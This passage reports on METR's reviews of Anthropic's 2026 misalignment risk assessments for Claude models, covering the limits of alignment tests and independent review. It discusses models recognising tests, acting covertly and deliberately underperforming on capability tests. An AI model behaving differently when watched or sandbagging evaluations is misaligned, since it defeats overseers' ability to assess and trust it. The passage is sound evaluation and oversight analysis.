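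METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, has applied this standard to Anthropic's assessments of whether its models might pursue harmful aims of their own. In March 2026, it reviewed a report on Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible (METR, 2026). Its main disagreement was about how sensitive Anthropic's alignment tests were. The model's ability to recognize tests might have weakened the results, and the tests had missed some minor misbehaviour. METR would have been less confident in its conclusion if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Public use is useful evidence because it doesn't share the tests' weakness, although a few weeks of it would reveal mainly frequent or conspicuous failures.

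Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* gives four arguments that its models are very unlikely to have a severe, pervasive and unnoticed problem. They are based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, the training of the current models, and alignment tests. Test recognition threatens the last argument most directly, and Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognize tests more often than it believes.

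The report also argues that the models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly. This argument doesn't require the models to behave the same way in tests and in use, but it needs new evidence for each more capable model, and Anthropic warns that the relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale. The argument can also fail if a model deliberately underperforms on capability tests.

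In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this part of the report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They did not have the level of access that Anthropic described in its announcement on independent evaluators. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change any conclusions before publication. A review of this kind can find weak reasoning, but because it judges the same evidence as the report, it could not reveal a problem that doesn't appear in that evidence.
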